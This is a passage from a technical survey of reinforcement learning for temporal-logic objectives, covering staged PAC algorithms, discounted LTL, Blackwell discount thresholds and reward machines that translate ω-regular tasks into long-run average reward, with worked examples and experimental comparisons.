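3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the goal from each state, using cautious estimates of the transition probabilities.
4. Output the policy that chooses the actions with the highest upper bounds.

Eventually the assumed smallest probability falls below the true one, and every later stage has a valid PAC guarantee. The tolerated loss also eventually falls below the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the next best, which is positive as in the corollary of Bozkurt and colleagues. Once both conditions hold, each stage k gives an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

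The failure probabilities 2⁻ᵏ have a finite sum, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. After some stage, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies. This is stronger than convergence of the satisfaction probability, which would allow every policy to be slightly worse than the best, and stronger than small average regret, which allows infinitely many bad policies.

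Palasamudram and colleagues show that the gap is at least (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|), where D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities of any single action. With ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, this bound is about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the tolerated loss doesn't fall below it until stage 193. By the estimate in their proof, the probability that a single simulation in that stage includes the rarest transition might be only 2⁻¹⁹⁴⁰. These are worst-case figures, and real gaps are usually far larger.

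Even so, the learner has no way to detect that it has reached the stage after which all policies are optimal. When the two bounds in step 3 meet, the policy is sure to be nearly optimal only if the bounds are valid, which requires the assumed smallest probability to be low enough. In stage 10 the algorithm assumes that no transition is rarer than 2⁻¹⁰. If it tolerates a 1% chance of error, it concludes after 4,714 failed pushes that the door never opens. If p is one in a million, the door stays shut for that long with probability 0.995. Both bounds then approach 1/2, the value of the side route, although the best probability is 1. The algorithm corrects the mistake around stage 20, after millions more pushes, but nothing in stage 10 reveals it.

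Palasamudram and colleagues tested a modified version, with fewer simulations than the theory requires, on nine standard models with ten runs each. The policies reached their final quality at stage 2 in the median model and at stage 2.3 on average. On a model of the dining philosophers problem, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so a learner that waited for them would have continued long after it had the right policy. The policies may have reached their final quality early partly because some models were easy. In one, the best probability of reaching the goal is 0, so every policy is optimal.

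The theorem concerns reaching a goal, but the task GF y requires visiting yellow infinitely often. Palasamudram and colleagues argue that the guarantee extends to all LTL tasks. In a known MDP, the highest probability of satisfying the task equals the highest probability of reaching a state from which some policy succeeds with probability 1. Which states qualify depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. A learner would also have to discover the possible transitions, and by the same staged argument it would eventually identify them correctly. Their argument seems sound, but they do not write out the combined algorithm or test it on a recurring task.

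They also mention that Hahn and colleagues' random endings can turn recurrence tasks into reachability tasks. But unless some policy can satisfy the task with certainty, the threshold for ζ depends on the environment. The learner would therefore have to raise ζ from stage to stage, just as it would a discount factor whose required value is unknown.

### Putting the discount into the logic

A designer can also change the task so that the discounted value is itself the objective. In 2014, Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman proposed a version of LTL with discounted temporal operators, in which a run satisfies a formula to a degree between 0 and 1, and studied how to check given systems against such formulas. In geometric LTL, which Michael Littman and co-authors proposed for reinforcement learning in 2017, each operator expires after a random time. If "eventually" has a 1% chance of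 expiring at each step, an agent that needs 100 steps to reach a goal gets there in time with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, consider the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL unclear and build on the 2014 logic. They give each operator about time a factor λ below one and also discount "next". The value of a formula on a run follows from these rules:

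- A label is worth 1 if it holds at the first step and 0 otherwise.
- ¬φ is worth 1 minus the value of φ, and "or" takes the larger of two values.
- X φ is worth λ times the value of φ from the next step on.
- F φ is worth the largest λⁿ times the value of φ from step n on, over all n.
- G φ is still short for ¬F¬φ.

F goal has value λⁿ if the run first reaches the goal at step n, and G safe has value 1 − λⁿ if the run first becomes unsafe at step n. A policy's value is the average over its runs.

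Small changes in a transition probability now have small effects. Suppose an agent's objective is to stay in a safe state, and it has two actions, one that never slips and one that slips with probability one in a million. In plain LTL, the wrong choice lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. With λ = 0.99, it lowers the value from 1 to about 0.9999. Only slip probabilities above about 0.0011 can lower the value by more than 0.1, so we know in advance which ones the learner has to detect. In effect, λ serves the same purpose as p_min in the algorithms above.

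Alur, Bastani and colleagues prove that PAC learning is possible for every formula in this logic. If two runs agree for the first T steps, where T is at least log ε/log λ for the largest λ in the formula, their values differ by at most ε. The learner can therefore stop each run after T steps, or 230 steps for ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.99. The learner in the proof has a separate state for every possible history of labels. In the alternating task, each step can be in yellow, red, blue or none of them, so there are more than 10¹³⁸ possible histories of 230 steps. The proof therefore shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but it does not give a practical algorithm.

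They compare four ways of specifying a task. A reward machine is a finite-state device that reads the labels of the run and gives a reward at each step based on its current state.

| Specification | Memory the best policy needs | Computing the best policy in a known MDP | PAC learning in an unknown MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine, discounted | Finite | Possible | Possible |
| LTL | Finite | Possible | Impossible |
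| Discounted LTL, any factors | Infinite in general | Open problem | Possible |
| Discounted LTL, one common factor | Finite | Possible | Possible |

Infinite memory can become necessary when a formula mixes two factors. In their example, the agent waits for a random number of steps k₀, then spends as many steps k₁ as it likes in a state labelled p₁, and finally moves to a state labelled p₂. The formula asks for a long stretch of p₁ that starts early, with factor λ₁ for the start and λ₂ for the length, and for p₂ soon, with factor λ₂. The value of a run is the smaller of

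λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁) and λ₂^(k₀ + k₁).

A longer stay raises one of these and lowers the other, so the best k₁ makes them about equal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best k₁ is about 127 steps after a wait of 10 and about 475 after a wait of 50. Since k₀ can be arbitrarily large, no policy with finite memory can always choose the best k₁, but such policies can get arbitrarily close to the best value.

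If all operators share one factor λ, Alur, Bastani and colleagues can build a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every run. The machine for a single label gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step if the label holds at the start, and 0 otherwise, so its return is 1 or 0. For ¬φ, they replace each reward c with 1 − λ − c. For X φ, they add a first step with reward 0.

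The case of "φ₁ or φ₂" is harder, because the machine must give rewards that add up to the larger of two returns before it is clear which will be larger. It runs the machines for φ₁ and φ₂ in parallel and tracks the difference between their total rewards so far, divided by λⁿ after n steps. When this number reaches 1 or −1, the machine with the lower total can no longer overtake the other, because its remaining rewards add up to at most λⁿ. From then on, the combined machine runs only the one with the higher total. The construction treats F φ as an infinite "or" of φ, X φ, XX φ and so on, and drops each option once it can no longer have the largest return. The machine stays finite, so any algorithm for discounted return can learn the task.

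For F goal, the resulting machine gives no reward until the run reaches the goal and 1 − λ at every step afterwards. This is the scaled single-discount reward for a goal that the agent never leaves, so delay again lowers the value of reaching the goal. With λ = 0.99, a goal that the agent is sure to reach in 100 steps is worth 0.37, less than an immediate goal that it reaches with probability 0.5. The best policy therefore takes the gamble and fails half the time. This is no longer an error under the discounted logic, because the formula itself gives the gamble a higher value.

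The frequency example comes out better because the logic takes the largest or smallest value over time instead of adding up rewards. If y holds at every second step, the value of GF y with λ = 0.99 is about 0.990, well above that of a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.6. But if y holds only at every 1,000th step, the value is about 0.010, even though the run satisfies the undiscounted formula. The certain loop has a higher value than the gamble only if y holds at least once every 52 steps.

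Discounting changes the meaning of some formulas more drastically. No run satisfies "p always holds, and p eventually fails", but in the discounted logic with λ = 0.99, an agent gets the highest possible value, 0.5, by keeping p true for 69 steps and then letting it fail. With λ = 0.99999, the best agent waits about 69,300 steps, so the memory it needs grows as λ approaches one.

Instead of discounting, a designer can set a fixed deadline, which makes every formula finitary and hence PAC-learnable. A goal that is sure to be reached in 100 steps keeps its full value if the deadline is at least 100 steps. But recurring tasks lose their meaning on finite runs. As Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out, GF p and FG p both require only that p hold at the last step.

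These logics suit a designer who prefers early success and can specify by how much. A designer who wants plain LTL has to choose λ close enough to one that the discounted formula ranks policies in the same order as the undiscounted one. λ must be above 0.9931 for the certain goal 100 steps away to be worth more than the immediate gamble. The designer can't calculate this threshold without knowing the distance to the goal.

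## Long-run average reward in place of discounting

A designer can also drop the discount factor and have the agent maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited run. For a given policy, this is

g = lim (1/T) · E[r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁)] as T → ∞.

(Under some policies with memory these averages never settle, and the usual definition then takes the lowest value that they keep approaching.)

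This criterion seems to suit the Büchi condition because both depend only on the tail of the run. Changing the first billion steps changes the sum of rewards by at most a billion, and that difference divided by T goes to zero as T grows. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit, delay and early visits no longer cause errors. The safe route averages 1 despite its 100-step delay, the risky route averages 0.9, and the policy that makes ten accepting visits before failing averages 0.

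Dropping the discount factor removes a parameter, but the frequency effect remains. In the frequency example, the certain action averages 1/2 and the gamble averages α, so the agent still makes the mistake of gambling whenever α is above 1/2, as Voloshin and colleagues also point out. These averages are the limits that the scores approached as γ went to one.

A run can satisfy the Büchi condition with an average reward of 0. If it visits an accepting state at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 visits in the first million steps but infinitely many in total. This cannot happen under a memoryless policy on a finite product, because each state of a recurrent class takes up a fixed positive share of the steps. Such a policy has a positive average exactly when its satisfaction probability is positive, but the size of the average depends on both that probability and the rate of visits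 to accepting states.

### Blackwell's theorem and its threshold

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values is either always zero or zero at only finitely many points. In the frequency example, the only such point is γ = 1/α − 1. Because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, some γ̄ below one is at least as large as all of these points, and the ranking of the policies does not change beyond it.

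A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. As γ approaches one, (1 − γ) times a policy's value tends to its average reward, so a policy with a lower average eventually has a lower value too. A designer who raises γ far enough under the single-discount reward will find a policy with the highest average reward. In the frequency example, that policy is the gamble whenever α is above 1/2.

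Grand-Clément and Petrik ask how close to one γ must be. The usual definition gives each Blackwell-optimal policy a discount factor above which it stays optimal, but other policies may also be optimal there. In their example, the agent chooses once among three actions and then collects a fixed sequence of rewards:

| Action | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, then 0 forever | 1 |
| a₂ | 0, 6, −8, then 0 forever | 6γ − 8γ² |
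| a₃ | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then 0 forever | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

a₁ is optimal for every γ ≥ 1/2, but at γ = 3/4, a₃ also has value 1, so an algorithm solving the problem there may return a₃. Every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal only above 3/4, which Grand-Clément and Petrik call the Blackwell discount factor. They add that a₃ does not have the highest average reward, but all three actions average 0 in this example.

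They also construct MDPs with two policies in which the optimal policy changes at each discount factor in any chosen list. Finding that the same policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore doesn't prove that it stays optimal for all larger γ.

Their main result is an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor. Suppose all transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with denominator m, and no reward has a numerator larger than R in absolute value. For an MDP with |S| states, the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

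η = 1/(2 · N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N), N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2 · |S| · R · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|.

The proof uses the fact that two policies can tie only at a root of a certain polynomial with integer coefficients. The number 1 is also a root, and distinct roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together.

The frequency example with α = 0.6 has five states, and m and R are both 5. The formula gives an η of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹², but the true threshold is 2/3. If the MDP is known, linear programming can handle such a discount factor in polynomial time because η has a manageable number of digits. A learner that updates values step by step cannot handle it, because its effective horizon would be about 6 × 10¹¹¹ steps.

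*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) expresses these thresholds as interest rates, where a lower rate corresponds to a γ closer to one, and extends them to two-player games. A rate is low enough for the game if it is below the thresholds of every MDP obtained by fixing one player's policy. But a better threshold cannot fix the frequency example, because the reward itself favours the gamble.

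### Why the reward needs memory

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, look for a reward such that any policy with the highest long-run average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective. They cover all ω-regular objectives, the class that Büchi automata can describe, which includes every LTL formula. The designer may use the states, actions, labels and formula to define the reward, but not the transition probabilities.

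They first show that a reward based only on the current transition is not enough. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. From the road, it can either stay on the road or turn off to the station, from which it returns to the road. All transitions are deterministic. A successful car visits the station once and then stays on the road forever, so its long-run average reward equals the reward for one step of staying on the road. A car that never visits the station has the same average. Whatever rewards the designer picks, if the successful policy has the highest average, so does this failing one.

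The example depends on history that an automaton already records. On the product, the car is in a different state after its visit, so a reward for driving on in that state alone separates the two policies. A second counterexample, in their appendix, is harder to escape. An agent at a crossroads must pass through marked cells infinitely often and has two actions:

- Action a leads with probability p₁ to a marked cell where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to failure.
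- Action b leaves the agent at the crossroads with probability p₂, and otherwise takes it through another marked cell and back.

If p₁ and p₂ are both 1, only a satisfies the task, so a step in the marked cell must earn more than a step at the crossroads. If both probabilities are slightly lower, the average rewards barely change, so a still earns more, even though b now succeeds with certainty and a only with probability p₁.

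Adding the automaton state to the reward does not help here, because the same two steps still dominate the averages. The two environments differ in whether certain transitions are possible at all, and a correct reward must depend on that.

### Paying for staying on course

Le and colleagues therefore begin with a designer who knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. They use a deterministic Rabin automaton and a reward machine that reads states and actions as well as labels. (Alur and colleagues had shown that no machine reading only labels can translate every LTL formula into average reward.)

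We can give the agent in the frequency example one more choice. Action A now leads to a home cell, where the agent can stay or go to a yellow cell that leads straight back home. Action B leads with probability α to another yellow cell that the agent never leaves, and otherwise to a dead end. The task is GF y. The current cell determines the automaton state, so we can leave the automaton out.

The machine uses a list of accepting recurrent classes that the agent can create by fixing one action in each state. This example has two such classes, the loop between home and yellow under "go" and the yellow cell behind action B. The list must cover every state that belongs to any such class. If a state is in several listed classes, the machine uses the first.

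The machine gives reward 1 at every step that starts in a listed state. If the agent takes an action there other than the one the class prescribes, the machine moves to a sink and gives no further reward. It has one state for each automaton state, plus the sink.

An agent that takes A and always goes to yellow now averages a reward of 1, because its steps at home earn as much as its steps in yellow. The gamble averages α, so the agent chooses correctly for every α below 1. A loop with 999 waiting steps would also average 1, because the machine rewards following a plan that is certain to keep producing accepting visits, however rare they are.

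The sink is necessary because home belongs to a region where the agent can satisfy the task but can also stay forever without doing so. If the machine gave reward just for being in that region, an agent that stayed at home forever would get an average reward of 1 and still fail the task.

With this machine, every run averages either 1 or 0, and runs that average 1 satisfy the task with probability 1. A policy's average reward therefore never exceeds its satisfaction probability. Conversely, following any policy until it reaches a listed state, and the prescribed actions from there, gives an average reward at least as high as the original policy's satisfaction probability. So the maximum average reward equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and a policy whose average reward is within ε of this maximum also has a satisfaction probability within ε of it.

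A policy's average reward can still be far below its probability of satisfying the task. An agent that stays at home for one extra step on each round satisfies the task with certainty but has an average reward of 0. This does no harm when the aim is to find a best policy, but the average reward of an arbitrary policy is a poor measure of how well it does the task.

### When the possible transitions are unknown

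To remove the remaining assumption, Le and colleagues add to the machine's memory a record of every transition of the product seen so far in the run, and a flag that is up or down. The machine computes its list of classes from the recorded transitions as if they were the only ones, and gives reward 1 when the flag is up and the current state is in a listed class.

The flag turns off when the agent deviates from the prescribed action through a transition that has already been recorded. A new transition turns it back on, because it may change the list. The table traces an agent that takes A, goes around the loop and then starts staying at home.

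| Step | Transition | New? | Reward | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start to home | Yes | 0 | Up |
| 2 | Home to yellow | Yes | 0 | Up |
| 3 | Yellow to home | Yes | 0 | Up |
| 4 | Home to yellow | No | 1 | Up |
| 5 | Yellow to home | No | 1 | Up |
| 6 | Home to home | Yes | 1 | Up |
| 7 | Home to home | No | 1 | Down |
| 8 onwards | Any | No | 0 | Down |

After step 3 the record contains the whole loop, so the machine starts giving reward. The first time the agent stays at home, it loses no reward because that transition is new. The second time, the flag goes down, and it never rises again because the agent has already seen every transition it can still reach. If the agent had kept going to yellow, it would have earned 1 at every step from step 4 on.

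The average reward observed so far can be misleading for a long time. Suppose each visit to yellow carries a one-in-a-million risk of falling into a dead end. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent falls, which takes about two million steps on average. The average reward over the whole run is still 0, which is also the satisfaction probability, because a long-run average does not depend on any finite initial stretch. With the same machine, the scaled discounted value at γ = 0.99999 is about 0.95, which would badly mislead a discounted learner.

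Le and colleagues prove that this machine preserves optimality for every ω-regular objective in any finite MDP, which settles a question Alur and colleagues had left open. But the machine's size is exponential. With five cells and two actions, there are 50 possible transitions and more than 10¹⁵ possible records. A learner would encounter only a small fraction of these records, but a table of values would need new entries after each new transition, because the record is part of the state. Two runs that discover the same transitions in a different order also pass through different states on the way.

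### Several long-run averages in one environment

The translation is useful only if a learner can maximise average reward. Differential Q-learning, an algorithm that Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton published in 2021, shows where the difficulty lies. It keeps an estimate Q for each state and action, as ordinary Q-learning does, and a single estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After each step it computes

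δ = reward − r̄ + (highest Q in the next state) − (Q of the action just taken)

and moves both that Q and r̄ a little in the direction of δ. If every state can lead to the same best average, r̄ can converge to it.

In the gamble example, the best average reward is 1 from the far yellow cell and 0 from the dead end. The dead end gives reward 0 and leads back to itself, so δ is −r̄ and Q keeps falling as long as r̄ is positive. In the yellow cell, δ is 1 − r̄, so Q keeps rising as long as r̄ is below 1. No single value of r̄ is right for both. An MDP is called multichain if a policy in it can have several recurrent classes. Le and colleagues' machine generally produces multichain MDPs because the agent cannot erase the machine's record. Le and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm proven to converge in the general multichain case.

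Average reward can also jump when the policy changes slightly. An agent that stays in a rewarding cell averages 1, but if it steps into a dead end with probability 0.000001 per step, it averages 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient methods inefficient, since these methods improve a policy by small changes. Discounted values change smoothly with the policy, and their updates are contractions whatever the structure of the recurrent classes.

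Le and colleagues use this by solving one discounted problem after another. In round k, they run a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

- discount factor 1 − 1/k,
- tolerated loss 1/k, and
- failure probability 1/k².

As in the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

It remains to show that the later successful rounds return a policy with the highest average. Let Δ be the gap between the highest average reward of any deterministic memoryless policy and the next highest. For γ close enough to one, every such policy's scaled value is within Δ/4 of its average. Comparing the learned policy with a Blackwell-optimal one uses this estimate twice, which costs Δ/2, and the tolerated loss adds at most Δ/4 once k is large. The learned policy's average is then within 3Δ/4 of the best. No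 policy but a best one is that close, so the learned policy is exactly optimal. (The paper prints 4Δ/3 at this point, which would not be enough, but its own inequalities give 3Δ/4.)

Applying this to the MDP combined with the reward machine gives an algorithm for every ω-regular objective, and hence for every LTL formula. With probability 1, all policies after some round maximise the satisfaction probability. This guarantee is as strong as the one Palasamudram and colleagues later gave for reaching tasks, and here too the learner cannot detect when it has reached that round.

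Discounting does not bring back the frequency effect, because the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step once a run has settled into a listed class. Delay and the early rewards of runs that later fail still affect the discounted value. Both effects fade as γ approaches one, but this can be slow. For the stuck door that opens with probability one in a million, the learner needs about a million rounds, each a complete learning problem with a longer horizon than the last. Le and colleagues suggest reusing the estimated transition probabilities from earlier rounds, which would save samples but not rounds. The earlier schedule, which doubles the horizon each time, needs only about 20 rounds.

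### Environments without dead ends

In 2022, Milad Kazemi and co-authors published a translation to average reward for a restricted class of objectives and environments. They extended it in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, which appeared in a journal in March 2026. They study agents that learn from one unbroken run, without resets.

The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The objective must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does after any finite sequence of steps is added to the front. F goal, FG y and GF y qualify. G ¬b does not, since one blue step at the front breaks it, so neither does the alternating task. The designer can make any formula qualify by putting F in front of it, but for the alternating task the new formula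 permits finitely many visits to blue.

Together, the two conditions imply that the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. If some policy succeeds with positive probability, there is a region where the agent can satisfy the task forever. The agent can keep trying from any state until it reaches this region, and nothing that happens on the way can make the task fail.

A reward of 1 per accepting visit is then enough. Under a policy with the highest average reward, all recurrent classes have the same average, because an agent in a worse class could otherwise move to a better one. If that average is positive, every class contains accepting visits, and the policy succeeds with probability 1. The rate of visits still affects which successful policy the agent chooses, but it cannot make the agent accept a risk of failure. In the frequency example, the dead end would need an exit, and an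 agent that lost the gamble could go back and repeat it until it won.

The product may contain traps even if the environment has none, such as the sink in the automaton for FG y. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state from any state, with a reward c < 0. Finitely many resets do no harm, because a run that satisfies an absolute liveness objective still satisfies it when a finite prefix is added.

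Infinitely many resets would break the guarantee, so the reward c for a reset must be negative enough to rule them out. Suppose the task is to settle in a yellow zone and touch a mark there infinitely often. In one zone the agent can stay forever and touches the mark every tenth step, for an average reward of 0.1. In another it touches the mark at 95 of every 100 steps, but must then leave yellow, reset and jump again. The second option fails the task but has an average reward of (95 + c)/100, so the agent prefers it unless c is below −85.

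Kazemi and colleagues prove that some threshold c* always exists. If every policy that resets forever does so in at least a fraction p of its steps, any c below −1/p is enough. The learner does not know p, which depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer still has to guess a parameter whose safe value depends on the environment. In their experiments, c = −1 was enough in eight of ten models, but one needed −2 and another −150. (These are values that they tuned by hand for speed, so they may not be the smallest that work.)

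The guarantee also covers only policies that are memoryless on the product. For FG y, an agent could stay in yellow for one step before resetting, then for two steps, then three, and so on. Its resets become so rare that its average reward equals that of staying in yellow forever. The agent still fails the objective because it leaves yellow infinitely often.

Some environments contain states that the agent passes through at first but can never return to. Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to these environments, but only for objectives, such as GF y, that also stay satisfied when a finite beginning of a run is deleted.

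### Measured results against discounted rewards

Kazemi and colleagues compared differential Q-learning with the schemes of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues on ten models with between 4 and 2,592 environment states. In one comparison, no method could return to the start. For each model and method, they tried 200 random parameter settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many models, no setting of the older schemes gave a policy that satisfied the task, while the average-reward method had some successful settings on every model.

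This does not isolate the effect of discounting, because the new scheme also added resets, while the older ones kept the traps in the product. A discounted learner with the same reset action might also have recovered from its mistakes, but the comparison did not include one.

In the other comparison, the older schemes could restart regularly, while the average-reward method still learned from one unbroken run. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all methods by hand and used a model checker to verify that the policies were optimal. The average-reward method was the fastest on three models, tied for fastest on one and slower than at least one older scheme on the other six.

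| Model | Product states | Average reward | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen lake | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
| Windy grid | 366 | 1.40 s | 1.81 s | 2.61 s |
| Double grid | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| Larger ring model | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

The models where the method was slower included the two largest products. These times support calling it competitive, but the abstract's claim that it is more effective than discounting holds only where the older schemes cannot restart.

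Average reward also lets the designer add a second goal. Among the policies that satisfy the task, Kazemi and colleagues look for one with the highest average of an ordinary reward. The best policy may need unlimited memory. For example, suppose GF a requires visiting one cell infinitely often, and another cell gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent should return to the first cell less and less often, so that its average reward approaches 1 while it still visits that cell infinitely often. A fixed schedule with k rewarded steps per round averages k/(k + 2), which the designer can bring as close to 1 as desired by increasing k.

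They obtain such policies by adding a bit to the reward machine. While the bit is off, the agent collects the ordinary reward. At each step the bit switches on with a small probability β, and the agent then earns less than the lowest ordinary reward until it makes an accepting transition. A smaller β makes these interruptions rarer and brings the average reward closer to the best possible. On seven small test models, all learned policies satisfied the task with probability 1. Six had an average reward within 0.005 of the best possible, and the seventh fell short by 0.1.
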